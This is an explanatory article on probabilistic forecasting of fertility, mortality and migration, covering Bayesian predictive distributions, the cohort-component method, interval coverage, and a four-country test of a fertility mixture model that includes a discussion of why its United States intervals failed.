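# Probabilistic forecasting of demographic rates and its use in decisions

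## Demographic rates and predictive distributions

Demographic forecasting estimates a population's future births, deaths and migration, and from them its future size and age structure. Governments use the results to budget for pensions and long-term care, and local planners use them to decide on schools and hospitals. Keilman and Mazzuco (2020) also count sellers of baby food among the users. Most statistical agencies publish one figure for each future year, often with a higher and a lower one beside it. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible outcomes and attaches a probability to each part of the range. The idea goes back at least to a 1949 paper by Törnquist, but agencies were slow to adopt it. Statistics Netherlands led the way in the 1990s, and the United Nations issued its first official probabilistic forecasts for all countries in 2014.

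### Rates

A demographic rate is a number of events divided by the time that people spent exposed to them. Demographers count the exposure in person-years. A woman who is 30 for the whole of a calendar year contributes one person-year at age 30, and a woman who turns 31 at the end of June contributes half of one. The age-specific fertility rate is the number of births to women of a given age divided by the person-years that women lived at that age. Here is an invented country in one year, with ages in five-year groups:

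| Age of women | Person-years | Births | Fertility rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 20–24 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.050 |
| 25–29 | 120,000 | 12,000 | 0.100 |
| 30–34 | 110,000 | 12,100 | 0.110 |
| 35–39 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.050 |
| 40–44 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 |

The total fertility rate (TFR) is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through every age group at these rates. She spends five years in each group, so the TFR is five times the sum of the rates, or 5 × 0.330 = 1.65 children. Where few people die young, a population needs a TFR of about 2.1 to replace itself without migration.

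The woman in that definition is hypothetical. She has the rates of today's 20-year-olds at 20 and those of today's 40-year-olds at 40, though these are different women with different histories. Real women belong to a cohort, meaning all women born in the same year, and the average number of children a cohort has had by the end of childbearing is its completed family size. The TFR and completed family size diverge when women change the timing of births. Suppose every cohort ends up with two children per woman, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year each year. Nine years' worth of births then spread over ten calendar years, and the TFR stays at 1.8 while the delay continues. Something like this happened in Europe. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, note that the TFR fell below 1.3 in much of Southern,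 Central and Eastern Europe in the 1990s, and that much of the later rise came from a slowdown in postponement. Completed family size avoids this distortion, but nobody knows it until a cohort reaches its mid-forties.

Death rates have the same form, with deaths at a given age divided by the person-years lived at that age. Demographers use the death rates for all ages to calculate life expectancy, the average number of years people would live if they faced the current year's death rates at every age. The net migration rate is immigrants minus emigrants, divided by the person-years lived in the country, usually per 1,000. It differs from the other rates because its denominator excludes the people who might immigrate, who live elsewhere. Bijak and Bryant (2019), in *Bayesian Demography*, rank uncertainty as usually lowest for mortality, which has a large biological component, higher for fertility,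 and highest for migration, which responds to many drivers and to people's own choices.

### From rates to a population

Forecasters use the cohort-component method to turn rates into numbers of people. They start with a table of the population by age and sex. They apply death rates to each age group to find how many people survive the year, move the survivors up by one year of age, apply fertility rates to the women to calculate births, and add net migration. This gives next year's table, and they repeat the procedure for as many years as they need. Edwin Cannan developed the approach in 1895, and by the 1930s it was common among statistical agencies. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) applies it to 237 countries and areas, by single years of age up to 130.

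Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, write the method as a short set of equations. With women only and two age groups, there are two of them:

n₁(next) = B₁n₁ + B₂n₂ + m₁

n₂(next) = S₁n₁ + S₂n₂ + m₂

Group 1 is women under 30, group 2 is women 30 and over, and each step is thirty years. S is the share of a group still alive at the end of the step. B is the average number of daughters that each woman in the group has during the step and that survive to its end, and m is net migration. Suppose there are 1,000 younger and 1,800 older women, with B₁ = 0.6, B₂ = 0.05, S₁ = 0.98, S₂ = 0.45, m₁ = 20 and m₂ = 30. Thirty years later there are 600 + 90 + 20 = 710 younger women and 980 + 810 + 30 = 1,820 older women.

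If fertility turns out higher, with B₁ = 0.75, the number of younger women after one step becomes 860. The number of older women is still 1,820, because they were all alive at the start. The higher fertility affects the older group only after a second step, when it has 1,692 women instead of 1,545. This is why an error in a fertility forecast affects the number of newborns immediately, schools some years later and pensions only after decades.

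The calculation is arithmetic. The uncertainty comes from the future values of B, S and m, and choosing them "is the hard part", as Raftery and colleagues put it. Keilman and Mazzuco review a further criticism, that the method has no feedback from the population to the rates. For instance, crowding might lower fertility, and a government facing decades of population decline would probably try to encourage births. Some agencies include such feedback. Statistics Norway, for example, lets future immigration depend on how many migrants already live in the country.

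### One number, variants and distributions

A forecast that gives one number per year does not show how far wrong it might be. The traditional remedy is to add a high and a low variant. For decades the United Nations made these variants by raising or lowering the total fertility rate (TFR) of its main projection by half a child in each future period. It still publishes high and low variants, and in the 2024 edition they differ from the main projection by 0.25 births per woman in the first five years, 0.4 in the next five, and 0.5 from 2034 on, in every country.

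Such variants have, in the words of Raftery and colleagues, "no probabilistic interpretation". Norway's official 2018 forecast, for example, put the population in 2060 at 6.5 million, with variants from 5.8 to 7.8 million. The low and high paths combined different assumptions about fertility, life expectancy and migration, and Keilman and Mazzuco point out that nobody can tell whether the chance of landing between them is 30, 60 or 90 per cent. The half-child rule has the same problem. In Egypt its variants for the TFR lie close to the limits of an 80 per cent interval, but it took a probabilistic model to show this, and the rule does not ensure that the same holds for Italy or Niger. The problem grows when variants are added up, because a high variant for the whole world assumes high fertility in every country in every year.

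Publishing variants also shifts responsibility to the user. Keyfitz (1984) wrote in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* that the agency is responsible only for working out its assumptions correctly, and the user is responsible for treating the result as a forecast. He remarked that a user who then picks the variant with the most agreeable numbers might as well choose among random ones.

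The third kind of forecast is a predictive distribution, which gives the probabilities of all future outcomes. A user can read from it a median, with half the probability on either side, or an 80 per cent prediction interval, with 10 per cent below and 10 per cent above. For Egypt's population in 2100, Raftery and colleagues found an 80 per cent interval from 96 to 184 million. Unlike variants, a distribution also gives the probability of a particular event. The summary of results of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability that world population will peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. A distribution shows users how much to trust the central figure, but does not make that figure more accurate.

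### How to compute a predictive distribution

Most of the distributions in question come from Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. A model of fertility has parameters, such as the average yearly change in the TFR, whose true values nobody knows. The forecaster begins with a prior distribution, the probabilities of the parameter values before seeing the data, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

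p(parameters | data) = p(data | parameters) × p(parameters) / p(data)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor on the right is large for parameter values under which the observed data were likely, and the division by p(data) makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is the posterior distribution. The forecast follows from it:

p(future | data) = ∫ p(future | parameters) p(parameters | data) d(parameters)

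This integral averages the distributions of the future under each possible value of the parameters, weighted by the posterior. (If the model starts from the latest observed rate, the first factor also depends on that rate.) Suppose the TFR is either falling, with posterior probability 0.7, or level, with probability 0.3. If it is falling, the chance that it will be under 1.5 in ten years is 0.8; if it is level, the chance is 0.1. The predictive probability is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. A forecast based only on the more likely trend would give 0.8.

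Realistic models have far too many parameters for such sums, so forecasters simulate. They draw one set of parameter values from the posterior distribution, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms. Holding those values fixed, they draw one random future path, called a trajectory. They repeat both steps thousands of times, and the collection of trajectories approximates the integral. Say the TFR is 1.60 today. The first draw gives an average change of −0.03 a year, and random shocks of +0.02 and −0.05 take the TFR to 1.59 and then 1.51. The second draw gives an average change of −0.01, and shocks of −0.01 and +0.04 take it to 1.58 and then 1.61. Forecasters sort the simulated values for a given year to find the median and the limits of any interval.

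The United Nations draws 2,000 trajectories for each country, each with its own path of fertility, life expectancy and net migration, and runs the cohort-component method on every one. For a region, it adds up the countries' populations within each trajectory before calculating percentiles, because adding the countries' upper limits generally does not give the region's upper limit.

Four kinds of uncertainty can enter such a calculation:

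- Parameter uncertainty is not knowing the true values of the model's parameters.
- Time-series uncertainty is the randomness of future years that would remain if the parameters were known.
- Model uncertainty is not knowing which of several models is right, or whether any of them is.
- Count uncertainty is the chance variation in the number of events when the rate itself is known: 1,000 women with a fertility rate of 0.1 will have about 100 births, but 90 or 110 would surprise nobody.

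Drawing the parameters repeatedly accounts for uncertainty about their values, and the random shocks account for random variation in the rates over time. In simple models the variances from these two sources add. Random variation in the number of events at a given rate matters for a small town but is almost negligible for a large country. A prediction interval reflects only the sources of uncertainty that the forecaster included. The probabilistic projections of 2024, for example, include uncertainty about past fertility but treat the starting population as known.

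Keilman, Pham and Hetland, in *Why population forecasts should be probabilistic*, review three ways to arrive at an interval: extrapolating time series, analysing the errors of old forecasts and asking experts. Time-series extrapolation need not be Bayesian, since a forecaster can estimate one best set of parameters and gauge its uncertainty by refitting the model to resampled data. The second method measures how far past forecasts had strayed after, say, ten years, and puts errors of the same size around the new forecast, assuming that future errors will be similar. Experts can supply ranges where data are thin, but their ranges may be wrong too. Keilman and Mazzuco mention a forecast based on expert opinion that put Italy's TFR for 2018 too high on average, because the experts had not foreseen how long the effects of the recession would last. Expert ranges can serve as a prior in a Bayesian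 model, and Keilman (2020), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, sees the Bayesian approach as particularly useful for combining opinion with data. Raftery and colleagues would not call a forecast from expert opinion Bayesian unless the opinion had been formally updated with data.

### Checking a forecast and acting on it

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast interval, which should match the interval's stated level. To measure it without waiting for future data, researchers hide the most recent years, fit the model to the rest and forecast the hidden years. Ciganda and colleagues did this for the United Nations' fertility model with 144 populations, forecasting fifteen years ahead from 1995, 2000 and 2006. Overall coverage was close to the stated levels, but this concealed a tendency to forecast too high for populations that started with a total fertility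 rate between 1.5 and 2.1. In that group, 19.6 per cent of outcomes fell below the 80 per cent interval, where 10 per cent should have.

Coverage figures are also less reliable than they look. Fertility in one year resembles fertility in the year before, and rates in neighbouring countries often move together, so a few hundred test values may hold only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. A forecaster can always achieve high coverage by using very wide intervals, which is one reason statisticians also use scoring rules that reward forecasts for being both narrow and accurate.

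Choosing an action from a probability distribution also requires a loss function, which assigns a loss to each combination of decision and outcome. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) presents decision theory as combining a probability distribution for what is uncertain with a loss function for the consequences of acting. Suppose a hospital staffs its maternity ward for 1,000 births. Each birth above that number costs it 3 units in emergency cover, and each birth below it wastes 1 unit in idle staff. If 900, 1,000 and 1,100 births are equally likely, the losses are 100, 0 and 300, and the average loss is 133. The hospital can calculate the average loss for every other staffing level in the same way and choose the level with the lowest average. When the two costs differ, that level is usually away from the middle of the distribution.

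## Births by mother's age in four countries

The cohort-component method requires a fertility rate for every age of mother, so a forecaster has to predict a whole curve for each year or cohort. In Sweden, the curve for recent cohorts has a single peak. The curve for England and Wales also has a hump at younger ages, and the American curve has a fainter one. One possible reason for the hump is that early motherhood has greater drawbacks for women with a long education than for others, so some women start having children early and others late.

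Hilton, Dodd and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting Fertility using Parametric Mixture Models*, built a Bayesian model that can produce both kinds of curve. They tried it on England and Wales, France, Sweden and the United States. They took births and person-years by the mother's age and year of birth from the Human Fertility Database, an international collection. They fitted the model to data up to 2006 and kept 2007–2016 for testing.

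The data stop at a different age for each cohort. In 2006, women born in 1956 had finished having children, women born in 1980 were 26, and girls born in 1995 were 11. So the model has to complete the curves of cohorts partway through their childbearing years and forecast the whole curve for cohorts that have had no births yet.

### Six numbers for each cohort

Hilton and colleagues write the fertility rate at age x, for the cohort born in year c, as a product:

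f(x, c) = θ(c) × ξ(x, c)

Here θ (theta) is the cohort's completed family size, and ξ (xi) is its age profile, the share of its childbearing that falls at each age, with the shares adding up to 1. If completed family size is 2.0 and 6.2 per cent of childbearing falls at age 30, the rate at 30 is 2.0 × 0.062 = 0.124 births per person-year. Writing the rate as a product separates how many children women have from when they have them, whereas the TFR mixes the two.

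The age profile is a weighted average of two curves:

ξ(x, c) = ψ(c) × g₁(x) + (1 − ψ(c)) × g₂(x)

The curve g₁ lies mainly over younger ages and g₂ over older ones, and ψ (psi) is the weight of the younger curve. Both are probability densities, so each has an area of 1 beneath it. Their mixture therefore also has an area of 1 and cannot change the family size. Suppose ψ is 0.3, and at age 30 the younger curve has a height of 0.02 and the older curve 0.08. The profile at 30 is then 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.062, as in the example above. The two curves are a compact way to draw a line with a hump, and the model does not assign any birth or woman to either of them.

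Hilton and colleagues tried three families of curve, gamma, Hadwiger and Weibull, for both the younger and the older ages, which makes nine versions of the model. A gamma/Weibull model, for example, has a gamma curve for younger ages and a Weibull curve for older ones. Gamma and Hadwiger curves always have their longer tail towards older ages. A Weibull curve can have its longer tail on either side, so it can fall steeply towards the end of the fertile years.

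Six numbers describe each cohort: the family size, the weight, and a location and a spread for each of the two curves. The model constrains the older curve's location to be at least two years above the younger curve's, because otherwise the curves could be swapped and fit the data equally well.

In the version that Hilton and colleagues tested, each of the six numbers follows a random walk, so its value for one cohort equals its value for the previous cohort plus a random step. The typical size of the steps is estimated from the data. The steps have no preferred direction, so the central forecast for a cohort with no births yet is close to the values for the cohort before it, and the uncertainty grows as steps accumulate. For women who are 26, births so far help a good deal in estimating the younger curve, but the estimate of the older curve depends mostly on earlier cohorts.

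For England and Wales, the gamma/Weibull version gives a younger curve that peaks between ages 20 and 25 and an older curve centred on about 33. The weight of the younger curve falls once the parents of the baby boom have finished having children. Completed family size rises slightly in the forecast and levels off at about two. The fit is slightly off for women born in 1950, which Hilton and colleagues attribute to the baby bust, the fall in births after the boom. A model organised by cohort cannot fully reproduce a change tied to particular calendar years, and this limitation also affects the American results.

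### Birth counts and overdispersion

The simplest distribution for chance variation in births is the Poisson, whose variance equals its mean. With 10,000 expected births, the standard deviation is √10,000 = 100, or 1 per cent.

Real counts usually vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. Women of the same age differ in ways that the data do not record, and the underlying rate also moves for reasons outside the model. If the rate varies around its expected value according to a gamma distribution, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution. *Rescheduled, not redefined* (2026), a study of death rates in old age, writes out its variance:

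variance = mean + mean² / φ

A smaller φ (phi) means greater overdispersion, and as φ grows the formula approaches the Poisson. If φ is 400 and 10,000 births are expected, the variance is 10,000 + 250,000, and the standard deviation is 510 instead of the Poisson's 100. A 95 per cent interval then runs from about 9,000 to 11,000, compared with about 9,800 to 10,200 under the Poisson. *Bayesian mortality forecasting with a Conway--Maxwell--Poisson specification* (2026) describes the same effect in forecasts of deaths, where ignoring overdispersion makes the intervals too narrow.

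Hilton and colleagues let φ vary smoothly with the mother's age, because a single value distorts the fit. With φ = 400, overdispersion raises the standard deviation of a count with 100 expected births only from 10 to 11.2, but it multiplies the variance of the large counts in this example by 26. Because estimation gives imprecise observations less weight, the model would fit the few births to 16-year-olds and 45-year-olds closely and tolerate errors at the ages when most women have children. *Structured dispersion modelling for mortality data using a Conway--Maxwell--Poisson specification* (2026) addresses a similar problem in mortality research. It notes that models of death counts typically have one dispersion parameter, and replaces it with separate parameters for ages and for periods.

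### Two stages or one

Older parametric forecasts worked in two stages. The forecaster fitted a curve to each year's rates, then fitted a time-series model to the curves' parameters as if they were measurements. The second stage left out any error in the curves, and most forecasters also treated the coefficients of the time-series model as exact.

Keilman and Pham (1998), in *Predictive Intervals for Age-Specific Fertility*, measured how much this matters for Norway. They fitted a gamma curve to each year's birth rates from 1900 to 1995, then forecast the TFR, the mean age at childbearing and the variance of that age up to 2050. They kept the two stages but carried the errors forward as far as they could. They gave years with a poor fit less weight in the time-series model, and drew the coefficients separately for each of their 10,000 simulated paths.

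With all of this uncertainty included, the 95 per cent interval for the TFR in 2050 ran from 0.5 to 6.1 children. Treating only the coefficients as known narrowed it by about a tenth (the paper gives 8 per cent in one place and 13 in another) and narrowed the interval for the mean age by almost a fifth. When Keilman and Pham treated the birth rates, the fitted curves and the coefficients all as known, the TFR interval ran from 0.75 to 4.7, which is 1.7 children narrower.

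Ignoring first-stage errors can also widen an interval. In the same simplified calculation, the interval for the variance of mothers' ages became about twice as wide. The estimated random shocks to that variance were much larger, probably because errors in the fitted curves were counted as real changes from year to year. The two-stage method therefore usually gives intervals that are too narrow, but sometimes gives ones that are too wide.

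An upper limit of 6.1 children is implausibly high for Norway, where the highest TFR on record is 4.8, in 1879. Keilman and Pham trusted their model only up to 2020 or perhaps 2030. A model can include every source of uncertainty and still be unrealistic over horizons for which it has no sensible limits.

*A unified approach to mortality modelling using state-space framework* (2016) describes how mortality forecasting moved gradually from two-stage estimation towards estimating everything together. Two-stage methods are still used. *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models* (2026) compares a two-stage method of forecasting deaths with an alternative, and cautions that the two-stage version's narrow intervals are a by-product of the method and do not guarantee better calibration.

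Hilton and colleagues estimate the curves, the random walks and the overdispersion in a single step. Every draw from their posterior distribution contains the six numbers for all cohorts, the typical step sizes and the values of φ, so the forecast reflects the uncertainty in all of them. A cohort aged 24 has had too few births to determine two curves from its own data, but the random walks supply likely values based on earlier cohorts.

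The model leaves out one source of uncertainty. The database often constructs births by cohort from births by calendar year, and the model treats the results as exact. Hilton and colleagues expect the effect to be small, which is plausible for four countries with good birth registration. Elsewhere it can be large. *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018) found that intervals for countries' TFRs had coverage below their stated level when forecasters treated past TFRs as known. Coverage was much closer to the stated level once the model allowed for errors in past TFRs.

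Hilton and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw from the posterior distribution. This algorithm treats a set of parameter values as the position of a particle on a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. It gives the particle a random push, computes its path from the laws of mechanics, and takes a point on that path as the next draw. Because the particle travels far at each push, successive draws resemble each other less than in simpler Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms.

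Hilton and colleagues fitted nine versions of the model to data from four countries, and seven of the 36 runs had problems, mostly because of Hadwiger curves. In the Weibull/Hadwiger run for France, the fit could not distinguish the two curves. Two other runs failed where the size of a random-walk step came close to zero, and Hilton and colleagues do not report their results. In the remaining four, simulation chains settled on different solutions, generally because the weight ψ approached its limit for some incomplete cohorts. Hilton and colleagues kept the solution that most chains had found or, where the chains divided equally, the one that better predicted observations left out of the fit. This is practical, but it discards part of the posterior distribution, so the intervals from those four runs are probably too narrow.

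### How an uncertain trend widens a forecast

The way parameter uncertainty and time-series uncertainty combine is easier to see in a model with one parameter. Suppose the TFR changes every year by a constant amount d, called the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ (sigma):

y(t) = y(t − 1) + d + shock(t)

Nobody knows d, so the forecaster estimates it as the average of the n yearly changes on record. That average contains n independent shocks, and its variance is σ²/n. The forecast for h years ahead is the latest TFR plus h times the estimated drift. It can go wrong because of the h future shocks, whose variances add up to hσ². It can also go wrong because the estimated drift is off, and this error repeats every year. After h years it is h times as large, and its variance is h² × σ²/n. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the variances add:

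forecast variance at horizon h = hσ² + h²σ²/n

The term hσ² is time-series uncertainty and h²σ²/n is parameter uncertainty. With σ = 0.05 and 40 yearly changes on record, the results are:

| Years ahead | Standard deviation, drift taken as known | Standard deviation, drift estimated | True coverage of an "80 per cent" interval that takes the drift as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.177 | 75% |
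| 20 | 0.224 | 0.274 | 70% |
| 40 | 0.316 | 0.447 | 64% |

Parameter uncertainty adds relatively little variance to a ten-year forecast. At forty years it adds as much as all the future shocks together, because the horizon is then as long as the record, and at longer horizons it adds more.

A simulation gives the same result only if each trajectory uses one drawn value of the drift for the whole path. If the drift were redrawn every year, the errors would largely cancel, and the standard deviation at forty years would be 0.320 instead of 0.447.

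The online textbook chapter *Prediction intervals* gives the same formula as σ√(h(1 + h/T)), where T is the length of the record. Software does not always apply it. Two common functions in R, a programming language for statistics, fit a random walk with drift, but according to R Documentation's *rwf* only one of them allows for the uncertainty of the estimated drift. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* shows the difference between the two functions. It also reports that for one widely used family of time-series models, intervals with a stated level of 95 per cent covered only 71 to 87 per cent of outcomes. Parameter uncertainty, choosing the wrong model and changes in the process itself each explain part of that shortfall.

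The random walks in the four-country model have no drift, so the model does not extend recent trends and the forecast variance has no h² term. Parameter uncertainty lies mostly in the size of the steps and in the starting point, since the six numbers for the youngest cohorts are uncertain. If v is the variance of the starting point, the forecast variance is roughly v + hσ², so distant forecasts spread more slowly than in the table.

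### The test on 2007–2016

Hilton and colleagues compared their forecasts with the freeze-rate forecast, which holds the latest rate at each age constant. It sounds like a low bar, but most published methods for completing cohort fertility do not clear it consistently. They measured the error as the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and actual rates, over all ages and test years. Here are the errors in births per 1,000 women for two of the nine versions:

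| Forecast | England and Wales | France | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze rates | 6.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 11.9 |
| Gamma/Weibull | 5.3 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Weibull/Weibull | 5.2 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 11.1 |

The gamma/Weibull model cut the error by a bit more than a fifth in England and Wales and in the United States. In France its error was 39 per cent larger than that of the freeze-rate forecast, and in Sweden 83 per cent larger. Weibull/Weibull had smaller errors than the freeze-rate forecast everywhere except Sweden. (The text of the paper counts the United States as a second defeat, but its own figures show a small win.)

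These results don't justify choosing Weibull/Weibull, because nobody could have known them in 2006. Hilton and colleagues also compared the versions on the earlier data alone, by estimating how well each predicts a past observation from all the others. Gamma/Weibull came first in all four countries, although the margin was sometimes too small to be decisive. A forecaster who followed that ranking would have done better than the freeze-rate forecast in two countries and worse in the other two. The ranking is a weak guide to forecasting ability because a missing past rate has known rates on every side, in age and in cohort, while a future rate has them on one side only.

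The freeze-rate forecast is a single number for each age and has no intervals. A fairly good central forecast with honest intervals could still be more useful to a planner, so coverage matters as much as the errors. In per cent, it was:

| Model and interval | England and Wales | France | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma/Weibull, 50% interval | 67 | 30 | 54 | 24 |
| Gamma/Weibull, 90% interval | 95 | 71 | 92 | 49 |
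| Weibull/Weibull, 50% interval | 57 | 64 | 50 | 34 |
| Weibull/Weibull, 90% interval | 82 | 99 | 82 | 84 |

The 50 per cent intervals from gamma/Weibull were too wide in England and Wales, about right in Sweden, and much too narrow in France and the United States. Averaged over the four countries, its 50 per cent intervals contained 44 per cent of outcomes and its 90 per cent intervals contained 77 per cent. The averages for Weibull/Weibull were 51 and 87 per cent, close to the intended 50 and 90.

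Hilton and colleagues caution that these figures do not strictly measure coverage, because each country supplies only one set of correlated outcomes. Even a perfectly calibrated model could therefore show 25 per cent coverage in one country and 75 per cent in another. Four countries are too few to tell an unlucky decade from a faulty model, so any explanation of the American result has to come from what happened to American births.

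### Why the American intervals failed

For every version that ran on American data, the 50 per cent intervals covered at most 43 per cent of the observed values. An earlier Bayesian method from a different family of models, calibrated on historical data from many countries, also had low coverage. Its 50 per cent intervals covered 36 per cent and its 90 per cent intervals covered 62 per cent. Hilton and colleagues remark only that the American data seem relatively difficult to forecast.

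The test period began almost exactly when American fertility started to fall. Kearney, Levine and Pardue (2022), in *The Puzzle of Falling US Birth Rates since the Great Recession*, show that the annual birth rate stayed between about 65 and 70 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 from 1980 to 2007, then fell to 55.8 by 2020, with no recovery when the economy improved. Most of the fall came from women under 30. Between 2007 and 2020 the rate dropped from 105.4 to 62.8 at ages 20–24 and from 118.1 to 90.0 at ages 25–29, while rates at older ages held steady or rose. HealthDay's *CDC* (2017), using official figures, reported that the teenage rate fell from 41.5 per 1,000 in 2007 to 20.3 in 2016. A forecast that held the teenage rate at its 2007 level would have been too high by 21 births per 1,000 at the end of the test, an error larger than the actual rate.

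A random walk without drift gives a central forecast near the last observed values. Under this model, rates can move in either direction, but a long run of steps in the same direction is unlikely. American rates at young ages fell year after year, so they soon dropped below the middle of the forecast distribution and kept falling. The Weibull/Weibull results are consistent with this explanation. Only 34 per cent of outcomes were inside the model's 50 per cent intervals, but 84 per cent were inside its 90 per cent intervals, so many outcomes were away from the centre but not far into the tails.

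The cohort structure probably made things worse. The decline started with the recession, which affected women of 18, 23 and 28 in the same years. The model has a random step between successive cohorts but no term for a bad calendar year. For a woman born in 1980, her cohort's births up to age 26 and the experience of older cohorts made the rest of the curve look fairly certain, so the intervals for her late twenties allowed little for an event that affected all cohorts at once. The fit for English and Welsh women born in 1950 had the same weakness.

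Kearney and colleagues doubt, however, that the recession explains more than the first few years of the decline. They found no strong link between the later decline and any particular policy or economic factor, and suspect that younger cohorts have different priorities about children, work and parenting. If they are right, a model organised by cohort has the correct structure, but it wrongly assumed small steps in no particular direction, when the actual steps were large and in one direction. Such a model would need larger steps or a trend, whereas a recession effect would call for a calendar-year term. Hilton and colleagues themselves suggest richer time-series models that could continue recent trends.

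Long stable periods in the data also lead to narrow intervals, whatever the model. Keilman and Pham re-estimated their Norwegian model on two periods. The fit to 1960–1995, which includes the steep fall in births around 1970, gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.6 to 5.6 for the TFR in 2030. The fit to 1975–1995, after most of the fall, gave 0.95 to 3.7. The American record before 2007 was longer than either period, but its last quarter-century had been very stable.

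The choice of curve also explains some of the failure. In the United States, the gamma/Weibull model had a smaller average error than Weibull/Weibull (9.2 births per 1,000 against 11.1), but its 90 per cent intervals contained only 49 per cent of the outcomes, against 84 per cent for Weibull/Weibull. Both versions used the same data and random walks, so the difference in interval width came from the shape of the younger curve. An interval from either version leaves out the uncertainty about which version is right. Averaging over several models is one way to include it.

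In a country as large as the United States, chance variation in the number of births is negligible, so the width of an interval depends almost entirely on the overdispersion and on the uncertainty about the six numbers. Understating either one makes the intervals too narrow and lowers their coverage.

Later work supports the idea that the break in the trend was the main problem. The doctoral thesis *Stochastic modelling and projection of age-specific fertility rates* applied a related hierarchical Bayesian model to 30 countries. It predicted about as well as the best existing methods overall, and better in countries "without a recent structural shift". Data on birth order might have made some of the American shift easier to follow. Kearney and colleagues found that first births fell most after 2007, from 27.6 to 21.9 per 1,000 women, while third and later births changed much less. A model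 that uses only the mother's age cannot distinguish first births from later ones. Ellison, Bijak and Dodd, in *Can Incorporating Parity Information Improve the Reliability of Completed Cohort Fertility Projections?*, have since built a Bayesian model that also uses the number of children women already have.

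## Completed family size of women still having children

Births recorded so far do not determine the completed family size of women who are still having children. By 2009, Czech women born in 1980 had 0.81 children on average. Those born in 1960 ended up with 2.03, but they had their children early. Czech women started having children later after the end of communism, and nobody could tell from the 0.81 whether the women born in 1980 would catch up in their thirties or have smaller families.

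### Freezing the rate or the slope

The freeze-rate forecast, the benchmark for the mixture model above, keeps the latest rate at each age, while the freeze-slope forecast extends the recent trend. Suppose the last five cohorts to reach 35 had rates of 0.048, 0.051, 0.054, 0.057 and 0.060 at that age. For a cohort born ten years after the last of these, the freeze-rate forecast is 0.060 and the freeze-slope forecast is 0.090. A gap of 0.03 at each of ten ages adds up to 0.3 children per woman, more than the difference in completed family size between many countries.

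The rate at a given age often rises or falls steadily for five or ten years, but no trend can continue forever, because rates cannot be negative and few women can conceive in their mid-forties. *Projecting the Contribution of Assisted Reproductive Technology to Completed Cohort Fertility* points out that the freeze-rate forecast underestimates the recovery at older ages while women are postponing births. In 2013, Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng proposed a simple compromise between the two rules, which extends the trend of the past five years for five more years and then freezes the rates. In the example, this gives 0.075.

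### A prior made from past cohorts

*Bayesian Forecasting of Cohort Fertility* (Schmertmann, Zagheni and colleagues, working paper 2012, journal article 2014) combines both rules with knowledge of the usual shape of fertility curves. The unknowns in its model are the fertility rates themselves, at 30 ages (15 to 44) for 40 birth cohorts (1956 to 1995), or 1,200 rates per country. Official statistics supply the rates up to about 2010. For later years, the prior distribution gives low probability to any set of rates unlike those of the past. Schmertmann and colleagues derived this prior from the complete records of 469 cohorts born between 1900 and 1949, most of them from the Human Fertility Database.

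They first looked for typical age patterns using singular value decomposition, which finds a few basic curves whose mixtures come as close as possible to all the curves in a collection. Three basic curves accounted for over 95 per cent of the variation around the average rates. Changing the weight of one mainly changes the level of fertility. The other two affect the average age at childbearing and the spread of ages.

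Next they measured how far real cohorts depart from such mixtures. For each historical cohort, they subtracted the closest mixture from the actual curve, leaving a remainder at each of the 30 ages. They then judged new cohorts against the usual size and pattern of these remainders. The penalty for a cohort's curve is roughly the sum of its squared remainders, scaled by that usual size and pattern. The penalty averages 27 over the historical cohorts (30 ages minus three basic curves). American women born in 1942 score 27.07, so their curve is quite ordinary.

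The penalty depends only on the remainder, so an unusually small family size adds no penalty. The forecast level of fertility then comes mainly from the country's own data, except for the youngest women, who have had hardly any births yet. A prior like this, which leaves some quantities entirely free, is called improper because its probabilities do not add up to 1.

Two further sets of penalties apply to change over time. At each age, Schmertmann and colleagues compared every cohort's rate with the freeze-rate and freeze-slope predictions from the cohorts before it. They squared the errors and divided them by the average squared error at that age in the historical data. With 30 cohorts to predict, each of these penalties averages 30.

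That makes 90 penalties: one for the shape of each of the 30 unfinished cohorts, and a freeze-rate and a freeze-slope penalty at each of the 30 ages. Calling them π₁ to π₉₀ and giving each a weight w, the posterior distribution is:

ln p(rates | data) = constant + ln p(data | rates) − ½ (w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + … + w₉₀π₉₀)

The weights matter because the freeze-rate and freeze-slope rules use the same recent rates, so their two penalties together do not provide twice the evidence of one. Suppose that, for a single unknown rate, the freeze-rate rule predicts 0.060 and typically misses by 0.004, while the freeze-slope rule predicts 0.063 and typically misses by 0.003. Adding both penalties at full weight gives a normal distribution with a mean of 0.062 and a standard deviation of 0.0024, which is smaller than the typical miss of either rule. Halving both weights leaves the mean unchanged and raises the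 standard deviation to 0.0034.

Schmertmann and colleagues had the same problem with 90 penalties. With every weight at 1, the penalties expected under the prior were between about 6 and 15, so the prior favoured surfaces much smoother than any in the historical data. They lowered each weight in proportion to the shortfall, recalculated the expected penalties, and repeated this 30 times, until each one matched its historical average. The final weights were between 0.07 and 0.89.

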